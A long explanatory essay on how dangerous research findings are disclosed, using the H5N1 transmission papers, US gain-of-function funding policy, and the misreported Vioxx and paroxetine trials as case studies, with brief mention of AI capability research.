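# How open and proprietary science disclose dangerous research findings, and whether AI developers should publish capability research

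## What makes a finding dangerous, and who decides whether it is published

A dangerous research finding is a true result that can lead to harm, either because someone can use it to hurt people or because someone withholds it from the people it would protect. Scientists publish their results by default so that others can check and build on them, and they rarely have a reason not to. An early exception came in 1946, when the United States made all information about nuclear weapons secret until officials formally released it, as Smith and Sandbrink recount in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022). Biologists and software security researchers have since argued over which of their results deserve similar caution. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question about capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more or to measure how much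 they can do.

### Two kinds of dangerous finding

A misuse-enabling finding is a result whose publication could help someone cause harm. For example, a university virologist might discover which mutations would let a cattle virus spread between people through the air. An adverse finding is a result showing that a product, model or experiment is itself harmful or unsafe, which its owner may have reason to hide. Engineers at a company that makes insulin pumps, for instance, might discover that the pump gives a double dose in hot weather.

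If the virologist keeps quiet, anyone who wants to start an epidemic has to find the mutations unaided, and most such people can't. If the pump company keeps quiet, its customers go on collapsing every summer while their doctors look for other causes. Publishing the pump's fault gives an attacker next to nothing, but it lets patients protect themselves and makes it hard for the company to put off the repair. So secrecy can reduce the harm from a misuse-enabling finding, and it usually increases the harm from an adverse one. (Usually, because a premature alarm does damage too: a patient who throws away a working pump is also in danger.)

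The standard academic term is "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition covers only the virologist, because it excludes harm from *not* spreading true information.

Some findings belong to both kinds. Customers can learn from a software flaw that a product is unsafe, and intruders can learn how to break in. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), by Lewis, Millett and colleagues, describes an example from biology. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so their paper suggested that smallpox might be altered to escape the vaccine. It also warned other laboratories that they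 could make something similar by accident, which was a major reason the Australian government judged it safer to publish. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. But Lewis and colleagues think "raising the alarm" may have to meet a higher bar as a reason to publish when the worst case threatens civilisation.

### Between full publication and silence

Full disclosure means publishing all details at once, without first warning whoever can fix the problem. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), it is meant to force defenders to act. Coordinated disclosure, which many people still call responsible disclosure, means first telling whoever can fix the problem, then publishing after a fix or a deadline. In software, the deadline is often 90 days.

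Coordinated disclosure only works when a researcher can report a flaw to someone responsible for fixing it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, gives convincing fake video as a case where no such party exists. Fake video exploits a feature of human eyesight, not a flaw in a vendor's product.

Redaction means publishing a result without its most dangerous details. In 2013 two papers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers asked to leave the toxin's genetic sequence out of the public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was known to work. Lewis and colleagues point out that this sharply limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin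 did work. The toxin was less of a threat than anyone had supposed, and the redaction had made that mistake harder to catch.

Redaction also can't remove every hazard. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which lie in specifics such as a pathogen's sequence, from idea hazards, which lie in a general idea. Sometimes the hazard is simply the demonstration that something is possible, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. An editor can remove a sequence from a paper, but readers will still learn from its conclusion that the work can be done.

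An embargo keeps a finished result from the public for a fixed period. The fixed date commits the holder to publishing in a way that a promise to publish "when it is safe" does not. Partnership on AI also describes delays that end with an event, such as another group coming close to the same result.

Managed access gives sensitive details only to vetted people while the general result is public. Smith and Sandbrink model it on a British database of patient data, which grants access only after screening the applicant and reviewing the research plan. Some systems go further and run a researcher's code on data that the researcher never sees. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) adds audit trails that show who looked at what. These controls slow honest researchers down, and if gatekeepers judge applicants by their institution's track record, they shut out capable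 people at unfamiliar institutions.

Staged release applies mainly to AI models. The developer releases a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many, and watches for harm before the next step. This works only if the harm shows up early and somebody can see it.

Complete silence is hard to achieve because attempts to suppress a finding can draw attention to it. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at suppression may infer that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues similarly object that late interventions can advertise a paper by causing a public dispute over whether it should appear. Both points favour deciding about publication before a manuscript exists.

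### Who decides in open science

In open science, researchers by default publish their methods and results for anyone to check, usually after peer review. The author is the first to decide whether to publish, and nearly all of an author's incentives favour doing so. Universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished work, and an author who waits may lose the credit to a rival. If somebody misuses the result, most of the harm falls on people other than the author. To protect the credit of authors who wait, Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper (a short code computed from the text, which later proves that the text already existed) and releasing the paper itself when it is safe.

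*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, an area where researchers were left to decide for themselves what to disclose. Of these papers, 57% acknowledged that their work was dual-use, meaning legitimate research whose results could also do harm, but only 15% reported a specific countermeasure. Researchers did not release their code for 43% of the papers, and some may have withheld it as a precaution without saying so, which would narrow the gap between acknowledging the risk and acting on it.

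The author's institution gains grants and prestige from a striking paper and could lose them in a scandal, but its formal duties can be narrow. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) reported that American rules then required federally funded institutions to assess only seven classes of experiment on fifteen pathogens and toxins. Canada required an assessment from every institution that worked with pathogens or toxins. Funders increasingly require grant holders to make data public, but also ask them to consider misuse. They have an advantage over everyone who makes decisions later, because they can act before the dangerous result exists.

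Journal editors gain readers and citations from a sensational paper. Musunuri and colleagues found that only a minority of life-science journals had written policies on dual-use risk. After disputes over papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox, editors and their advisers eventually chose to publish. But one journal turned down manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax on security grounds.

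Peer review does not fill the gap, because it is meant to check whether a finding is valid, not whether it is dangerous. A referee checks that the controls were adequate and that the data support the conclusion. A method for making a virus deadlier can pass that test, and it is more useful to an attacker if it is sound. Few referees have any training in assessing the potential for misuse, and Musunuri and colleagues are uncertain whether any kind of peer review can reliably catch it.

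Preprint servers, where authors post papers before review, remove even this check. In one analysis that Smith and Sandbrink cite, 68% of servers screened submissions in some form. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword filter over 52,713 papers on bioRxiv, the main biology server, and kept 2,361. A language model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of those and flagged 232 for content close to official categories of concern. If the rest of the filtered papers are similar, about one preprint in a hundred across the server would be flagged. This estimate is uncertain because no experts checked the flags at scale, the model's scores varied between runs, and mentioning how a virus spreads in an abstract is far from giving instructions for causing harm.

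Governments usually don't decide whether a finding is published. Since 1985, American policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification and export controls for the exceptions.

### Who decides in a company

In proprietary research the company owns the result, and its staff decide what to publish, usually through publication review, a check of each paper before release. Research managers have some reason to approve papers, since talented scientists like to work where they can publish. Lawyers have less reason to approve them, because a paper can reveal a trade secret or later become evidence in a lawsuit, though a record of careful review may impress a regulator. Product leaders care most about competitors. Bostrom notes that exclusive possession of information is central to many firms' business model. Openness can still benefit such firms,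 for example when a company gives away software that the rest of the industry then builds on.

The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose argument Cybersecurity Wiki summarises in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for disclosing or concealing information from the competitive motive. Both motives can lead a company to withhold a finding that enables misuse, and outsiders can't tell which one did. Partnership on AI warns of companies protecting their intellectual property and calling it responsibility. The two motives conflict when a finding is adverse, because publishing it benefits the company's customers, while the company loses sales and risks lawsuits.

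Academic scientists tend instead to publish too much, but they too have reasons to withhold an alarming result. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing.

### Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

A well-meaning decider still needs a way to judge what to do with a finding that enables misuse. In 2004 Swire proposed a two-by-two grid, described in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, that plots how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) broke those two quantities into factors to test whether AI researchers could safely adopt the disclosure practices of software security. They tentatively concluded that openness improves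 security less in AI than in software. Their framework covers only the effect of publication on misuse, not the general benefits of science, so a paper that would increase misuse on balance might still be worth publishing.

Counterfactual possession is the chance that attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. Publishing adds little danger if attackers would have found the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, and little protection if defenders already know of the problem. Researchers often also argue that some other group will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count this argument, because every group could make it about every other. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. But a single group can't decide for the field. Partnership on AI describes an organisation that delays its work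 to prepare safeguards while a competitor launches a similar system without any. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule seems right for a journal or a funder, which can bind many groups, and more doubtful for a laboratory acting alone.

The next factor is whether an attacker can absorb and apply the knowledge. The attacker has to find the research, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Some papers contain everything needed, while others supply one part of a project that also takes money, equipment and years of practice. Defensive research can also help attackers. For example, the design of a detection system is useful to people who want to evade it.

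The remaining factors concern defence. The first is the resources for finding solutions, meaning the additional people and organisations that will work on the problem once they hear of it. The second is whether an effective solution is available. A superficial change may remove the weakness, but the weakness may also be part of the system's foundations, and some attacks overwhelm any defence. The third is how hard a solution is to spread. The owner of a website can fix it centrally, but a fix that requires millions of people to change their locks or their habits may never happen. Shevlane and Dafoe offer no formula for combining the factors, but they say that a larger potential harm magnifies the net effect of publication, whether good or bad.

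Publication matters most to people who could use a result but not discover it, a middle group that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". In the cattle virus case, a state weapons laboratory might find the mutations on its own, and an angry amateur could do nothing with them, but the paper could enable a trained microbiologist who has a laboratory and a motive but would not have thought of the idea. Who belongs to this group depends on the type of knowledge. It includes almost every expert if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and it can also include people with hardly any skill if the publication contains ready-made attack code. Lewis and colleagues conclude that easily discovered facts are fairly safe to share when the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, but risky when they are many and unskilled, because having to make even an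 easy discovery would have stopped a lot of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the framework can also cover unintended harm, with careless users in place of attackers and repair of the technology as the main defence. Applied to the insulin pump, the framework strongly favours disclosure, because patients have almost no chance of discovering the fault on their own, the company can repair it, and nobody needs the fault kept secret.

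### Why software and biology formed opposite habits

Attackers may well find a flaw in a web browser without help, since software has a steady supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Swire adds that secrecy soon stops working here because attackers can easily probe mass-market software many times and learn from each attempt, whereas a hidden minefield may surprise an army the first time. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. So disclosing the flaw after a short warning to the maker mostly helps defenders.

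A method for making a virus spread more easily scores differently on nearly every factor. There is no vendor to warn, and any solution has to reach people individually. A vaccine may take years, and some viruses, such as HIV, have none. Few would-be attackers could make the discovery themselves. However, working with viruses takes hands-on skill that papers rarely convey, so many readers could not apply what they read. This factor favours openness, but Smith and Sandbrink think that detailed published protocols are lowering the barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a single study, which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

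Each field's situation shaped its habits. Security researchers break systems to get them fixed, publish how they did it and distrust anyone who asks them not to. Their publishing venues reward this. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reports that security conferences favour papers on attacking AI systems, while general AI venues are closer to balanced, with 332 papers on attack and 297 on defence. Biosecurity specialists discourage people from looking for new ways to cause a pandemic and speak guardedly about the ones they know.

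Disclosure habits from one field can work poorly in another. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a way to derive a building's master key from any one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing was normal by the standards of software security, but locks had no equivalent of a software patch, and he wrote that no simple fix would fully work short of giving up master keys.

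Biosecurity specialists are much more cautious about publishing than most biologists, who mostly worry about natural disease. Natural pathogens can't exploit published research, so openness during an ordinary epidemic speeds up the response and does no harm. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors". Publishing the mutations that make a virus more contagious helps a bioterrorist, but withholding them makes natural outbreaks harder to detect, because the people who monitor them don't know what to look for.

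## The bird-flu transmission papers, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 two laboratories discovered how a deadly bird-flu virus could start to spread through the air between mammals, and both wanted to publish their findings. The virus, H5N1, was devastating bird populations. Few people were known to have caught it, probably through direct contact with infected birds, but more than half of them had died. The virus did not pass from person to person, though public health officials worried that it might mutate and start to do so.

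Ron Fouchier led one of the groups, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each group produced an H5N1 virus that travelled through the air between ferrets, the animals that researchers commonly use to model flu transmission in people. The United States health department had paid for both projects, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. A ferret is only a model, though, and scientists went on to dispute what exactly the experiments had demonstrated, as Rappert (2014) notes in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

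### From the announcement to print

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. He called the experiment "stupid" and the outcome "very bad news". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) describes the uproar that followed. Reporters seized on his remark that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and it soon came out that he had sent the journal *Science* a paper with all the details. Kawaoka had sent a similar paper to *Nature*.

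American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both manuscripts. The government had created this panel of outside experts in 2004, after a series of papers with obvious potential for misuse, including one on synthesizing poliovirus (Resnik 2024, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish only after removing "certain details that could enable the direct misuse of the research". Its chair explained that members thought the possible harm of full publication outweighed the benefit. They still wanted people with a legitimate need to have the details, and the government was looking into some form of secured access.

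In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended the research but agreed to pause any work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause was meant to last 60 days, to give governments and scientists time to decide what to do, but it lasted a year. Meanwhile the editors of *Science* and *Nature* agreed to redaction on the condition that the American government could get the missing details to scientists who needed them.

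The World Health Organization (WHO) brought experts together in Geneva in February, where they heard unpublished information about the experiments. They agreed that the journals should publish both papers in full and that restricting access was impractical.

At the end of March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts, new epidemiological data and classified security information. By then redaction was no longer an option, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), so members had to choose between full publication and none. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other. It is hard to conclude much from the reversal because the manuscripts, the evidence and the available choices had all changed since December, and some members may still have preferred redaction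 but thought full publication better than suppression.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence for his manuscript, and he had applied for one by late April 2012. The government was claiming a legal power over the text, whereas everyone else who tried to influence publication had relied on persuasion. *Science* published the paper in June, nine months after the Malta conference, and Kawaoka's paper also appeared in full that year.

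### Why redaction failed

The board had no legal authority to stop either paper or order changes. This probably mattered less than it seems, because the editors were willing to cooperate. The journal that left out the botulinum toxin sequence in 2013 also did so voluntarily.

The editors' condition was the larger problem, because no system existed for sharing the details with vetted scientists. While the two finished papers awaited publication, someone would have had to decide who counted as a legitimate reader, check applicants from many countries and stop recipients from passing the details on. Nobody managed to set up such a system for flu researchers worldwide in the winter of 2011–12, though a company has since made managed access work for a biological finding.

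An American list of approved readers would also have caused trouble abroad. WHO member states had recently agreed, after hard bargaining, on a framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them, and critics feared that redaction would undermine it. A country that hands over samples from its own patients has good reason to object if it can't read what foreign laboratories learn about the virus. The Dutch licence complicated redaction further, according to Murdock and Koepsell, presumably because sending the redacted details to approved readers abroad would also have been an export.

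Besides, Fouchier had already told a conference that H5N1 could become airborne in mammals, and the press had reported it. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard was already public, and redaction could protect only the data hazard (the specific mutations). That might still have been worthwhile, since a moderately skilled group that didn't know which mutations to try would have had much more work to do. But the announcement had reduced the benefit of redaction, which would have hindered flu researchers as much as before.

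Murdock and Koepsell think the trouble started much earlier, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that held the contract with Fouchier's department, agreed to fund the work. NIH could have avoided at least some of the controversy by thinking harder about what the experiments might produce, or by making Fouchier explain it. Once he had the result, he stood to gain from a prominent paper, and the contract gave him little reason to withhold it.

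### Was it worth publishing?

The main argument for publishing was that the people who monitor bird flu need to know which mutations to watch for. According to the public radio station WFDD (2023), supporters said that scientists sometimes have to alter a virus in the laboratory to see what it might become, because viruses mutate constantly in nature. Anthony Fauci, who then headed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, and that scientists needed to anticipate it.

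The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), one of the fiercest critics of this view, replies to Fauci in *The Fauci factor* that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that the next one after the H5N1 papers came from a coronavirus. This is a good reply to anyone who promised to forecast the next pandemic, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a laboratory testing H5N1 samples is better off knowing which mutations to look for. That claim hasn't had a real test, because H5N1 hasn't caused a human pandemic.

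Supporters also expected the research to help with vaccines and drugs. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff made a similar argument in an August 2026 newspaper commentary, writing that "gain-of-function" research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating potential pandemic diseases. The term generally covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, but in this debate it usually means making a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) accuses Lipkin and Fischhoff of conflating the two meanings and asks for a single diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from the dangerous kind of research. The question is fair, but Wain-Hobson is a campaigner, and his challenge is no substitute for a literature search.

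The case against publishing was that a state or a terrorist group could use the papers to make a virus that nature might never have produced. Critics also worried that the virus might escape from a laboratory by accident. Cutting the mutations out of a paper could reduce that risk only by limiting how many other laboratories made the virus, because the laboratories that did the research already had it.

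Accidents came to seem more likely in 2014, when American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of these incidents involved an enhanced virus, but these laboratories should have had some of the best safety procedures anywhere. A group of scientists then called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had weighed the risks and benefits objectively. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work could be done safely and that its benefits were too unpredictable to weigh accurately.

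Because nobody can predict the benefits of basic research, Epstein does not demand a strict risk-benefit test for most of it. If an ordinary project leads nowhere, the funder loses some money. But if a project could start a pandemic, he argues, its supporters need to name specific benefits that exceed the risk, because otherwise the unknown value of knowledge could justify any risk. No one weighed the H5N1 research this way in advance. The government's contractor delivered its risk-benefit analysis of such research in April 2016, almost four years after the papers came out.

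Nobody has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to either paper. That is mildly reassuring, but biological attacks are so rare that we'd expect a decade or so without one even if the papers had made an attack somewhat easier. The evidence that publication helped is also thin. Neither side can point to an event that would have gone differently if the journals had removed the mutations.

### How often journals flag a paper

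Few papers ever reach a national board. For most, the only security check before publication is whatever the journal does itself. In 2003 a group of 32 editors, mostly from American journals, agreed on voluntary guidelines for changing or rejecting papers when "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". Rappert collected some of the results:

- The American Society for Microbiology sent 3 papers for extra security review, out of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to its journals after it adopted the guidelines. That is about one in 5,300.
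- Nature Publishing Group identified 28 papers with dual-use potential among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, or about one in 2,600. It rejected none of them for that reason.

Screening by funders produced similar numbers. By the end of 2006, the Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, had flagged three grant proposals for extra scrutiny and judged that, on balance, none was of concern. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more and rejected both for insufficient scientific merit.

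These counts are good evidence that screening placed very little burden on authors. In 2003 even some of the editors who signed the guidelines feared that security checks would hold back science, but that didn't happen at these journals in these years. The counts are much weaker evidence that dangerous papers are rare. A low rate is expected because most biology has nothing to do with making pathogens more dangerous, but editors who can't recognise dangerous papers would also produce one. Several scientific academies and funders thought that practising scientists were largely unaware of how others might misuse their work. Independent experts would have to reread a sample of the papers the editors passed to estimate how many dangerous ones they missed.

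Rappert finds the numbers odd for another reason. After 2001 the United States increased its biodefence research funding by billions of dollars, much of it for civilian work of the type that ought to raise concern, yet the number of flagged papers stayed tiny. He suggests that how reviewers identify and weigh risks partly explains this. An editor can see a paper's benefits on the page, but the harm depends on what an unknown person might do with it years later. The absence of rejections at Nature Publishing Group may reflect this difficulty as much as the safety of the 28 papers. Authors may also have decided not to submit results that worried them, and the count would miss those.

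Sharma and colleagues screened biology preprints much more loosely, and their results suggested a rate nearer one in a hundred. The count depends strongly on what the screener is looking for, so the gap doesn't mean that editors missed 25 papers for every one they caught. The journal figures are also all more than ten years old.

### From the manuscript to the grant application

American policy after 2012 dealt mostly with research proposals. Shortly after the board's March meeting, the government introduced the short list of experiments and agents that institutions would later have to assess, and told its funding agencies to check proposals against it. An agency could ask for safeguards or refuse funding. This rule would have covered both H5N1 projects.

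In February 2013 the health department added stricter conditions for funding work that would make H5N1 more transmissible. One was that natural evolution could produce the same virus. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. If a virus would never arise outside the laboratory, studying it protects nobody, and only the research itself could cause an outbreak.

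To get the funding, researchers also had to expect to share their results broadly. A project whose results were likely to need redacting was therefore ineligible, so the dispute over publication would come up before the experiment. The condition affected only researchers who wanted the funding. Fouchier declared that he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued his studies with European Union money.

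After the laboratory accidents of 2014, the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review for experiments that would make a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Under the new rules, researchers who had been expected to share results "broadly" had to communicate them "responsibly", which left room to withhold some information.

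Seven years later, the department had reviewed four proposals under these rules. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another and refused the last. An outside survey allows a comparison that wasn't possible for the journals. In it, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of them may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Otherwise, Epstein says, most of this research was going unreviewed, and he finds neither explanation very reassuring.

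In May 2024 the White House merged the earlier rules into a single policy. It dropped the No Blue Sky principle, which Epstein finds hard to explain. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump directed officials by executive order to replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work.

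The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if it could seriously harm society. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal meets this definition. An independent review body checks that borderline projects stay outside the ban. Anyone whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours, and failure to recognise or report it can lead to a loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

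The policy's guidance on publication is mostly advisory. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter checks than ordinary peer review. If a journal asks for details, the authors have to describe their precautions. But every borderline project must have a plan for reducing its risks, which funded researchers must follow and which can include warning a journal's publisher before submitting a paper. Research institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, although the policy gives no test for deciding which findings do. The policy's definition of serious harm can include an information hazard, so reviewers could oppose a project because of what readers might do with the eventual paper.

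Control has therefore moved largely from publication to funding, and grant conditions now include some control over publication. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary of the policy, denies any intention to impede researchers who conduct or publish basic or applied research. But in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting exactly the type of experiment Fouchier and Kawaoka did, which would leave nothing to publish. The policy's wording supports his reading.

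Acting this early also prevents laboratory accidents, which redaction can't, but officials have to judge results that nobody has yet. A journal that removes too much can print the rest later, but if a funder refuses a useful experiment, nobody may ever learn what it would have found. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the pause that began in 2025 halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the new policy could be either too permissive or too restrictive.

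Much depends on how agencies apply the policy. They have until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged research on hold until both are in place. The policy does not cover purely computational work, even software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It still works through federal funding, so institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring this advice may count against them if they apply for funding later. The 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding, but according to the policy, stopping dangerous work at every American organisation would take a new law. For now, companies that pay for their own experiments mostly decide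 what to study and what to tell the public.

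## Drug makers and unfavourable trial results: Vioxx and paroxetine

A drug company usually designs, pays for and owns the trials of its own product. To sell the drug in the United States, it has to submit those trials to the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but before 2007 no American law required it to publish the results. Doctors mostly learned about new drugs from medical journals, and the company chose which results to submit to those journals. For both Merck's painkiller Vioxx and SmithKline Beecham's antidepressant paroxetine, a peer-reviewed journal published a paper that made the drug look better than the company's own data did.

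### The heart attacks in the Vioxx trial

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a drug meant to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. To test this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial on 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. One group took 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day, and the other took 500 mg of naproxen, an older painkiller, twice a day. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the drugs relieved arthritis about equally well, and rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut. But more people on rofecoxib had heart attacks. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, the results couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does.

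The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000. The paper gave the heart attacks only as percentages and described the difference as a reduction with naproxen. Five years later the journal's editors printed the counts behind those percentages, which were 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, in groups that had spent almost the same total time on treatment (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen 2005, *Expression of Concern*). To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, a large effect for a painkiller.

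The paper also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Including them makes the count 20 to 4 and raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. According to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Merck answered that the three cases "did not materially change" the conclusions and that it had left them out because they were reported after its cut-off date. A cut-off date is a legitimate precaution because it keeps a company from choosing to stop counting when the results look favourable. Merck also had a point about the overall risk, which was alarming with or without the three cases.

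The omission mattered more for patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, who made up most of the trial. All three missing heart attacks were in this group. Leaving them out gave 9 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, and the paper concluded that the risk for these patients differed from the risk for the small group who did need aspirin. The full count was 12 to 4. Chance could still explain this larger difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk (0.91 to 12.78) only just includes 1. A doctor who saw the full count would have had much less reason to think that Vioxx was dangerous only for people with heart trouble.

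Lawyers suing Merck later subpoenaed a memo dated 5 July 2000. It showed that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication, when two rounds of revision remained. The editors also examined a diskette and found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it. Curfman told HealthDay that a Merck editor had deleted the data. The cut-off date doesn't explain this deletion, because the data were already in the draft.

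Merck reported the three heart attacks to the FDA in August 2000. In February 2001, less than three months after the paper came out, the FDA posted a review on its website that gave the correct count. The journal's editors saw the count that year but assumed that the authors had learned of the cases too late to include them, and they printed no warning until December 2005. Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, although in 2002, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, another group had used the FDA's data to report a statistically significant increase in serious heart and clotting problems on the drug.

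A placebo-controlled trial settled the question. Merck wanted to know whether rofecoxib could prevent colon polyps, so it gave the drug or a placebo to 2,586 people who had already had them. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. A placebo can't protect the heart, so the naproxen explanation couldn't account for the difference. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, as Nissen (2006) describes in *ADAPT*.

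*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites a published estimate that Vioxx caused as many as 120,000 heart attacks and similar events among Americans, of which between 40,000 and 60,000 were fatal. The estimate covers the drug's whole time on the market, including more than a year before the VIGOR paper appeared. Nobody knows how many of these patients would have avoided the drug if the paper had been complete.

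Like the VIGOR report, the report of another Vioxx trial, ADVANTAGE, was incomplete, omitting some participants' deaths. Its first author later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first draft and sent it to him to edit. The published report of a trial of celecoxib, another company's rival drug, described fewer ulcers after six months of treatment, although its authors already had the twelve-month data, which showed no advantage.

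### Study 329

Paroxetine, which SmithKline Beecham sold as Paxil, was one of the most widely used antidepressants for adults. In Study 329, the company tested it on 275 adolescents with depression, who took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 paper on the study was the first from several trials of the drug in young people, and it presented paroxetine as safe and effective for them.

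In 2004 the attorney general of New York sued the company, by then part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), for consumer fraud. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, he alleged that GSK had suppressed and misreported trial data to create a false impression of the drug. GSK settled that year for $2.5 million and agreed to post its trial results online. The payment was trivial for a company of that size, but the posted results let outsiders examine trials that had never been published in a journal. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used them to analyse every company-sponsored trial of paroxetine for those conditions, published or not.

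A new team reanalysed Study 329 in 2015 as part of an initiative to republish abandoned or misreported trials. The team obtained the original case report forms, on which clinic staff had recorded what happened to each patient, for 34% of participants. The company's records put some adverse events in the wrong category. For example, they might list "mood lability" where the form described something closer to suicidal behaviour. The team may have missed other mislabelled events because it had forms for only a third of the patients. It concluded that the trial had shown paroxetine to be neither effective nor safe in adolescents.

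The second paper appeared fourteen years after the first, and doctors could cite the first throughout that time. Flawed trials of this kind still cause trouble. In August 2026, Gong, Zeng and colleagues published *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, which also examined how far old trials with unreliable data had swayed the estimates.

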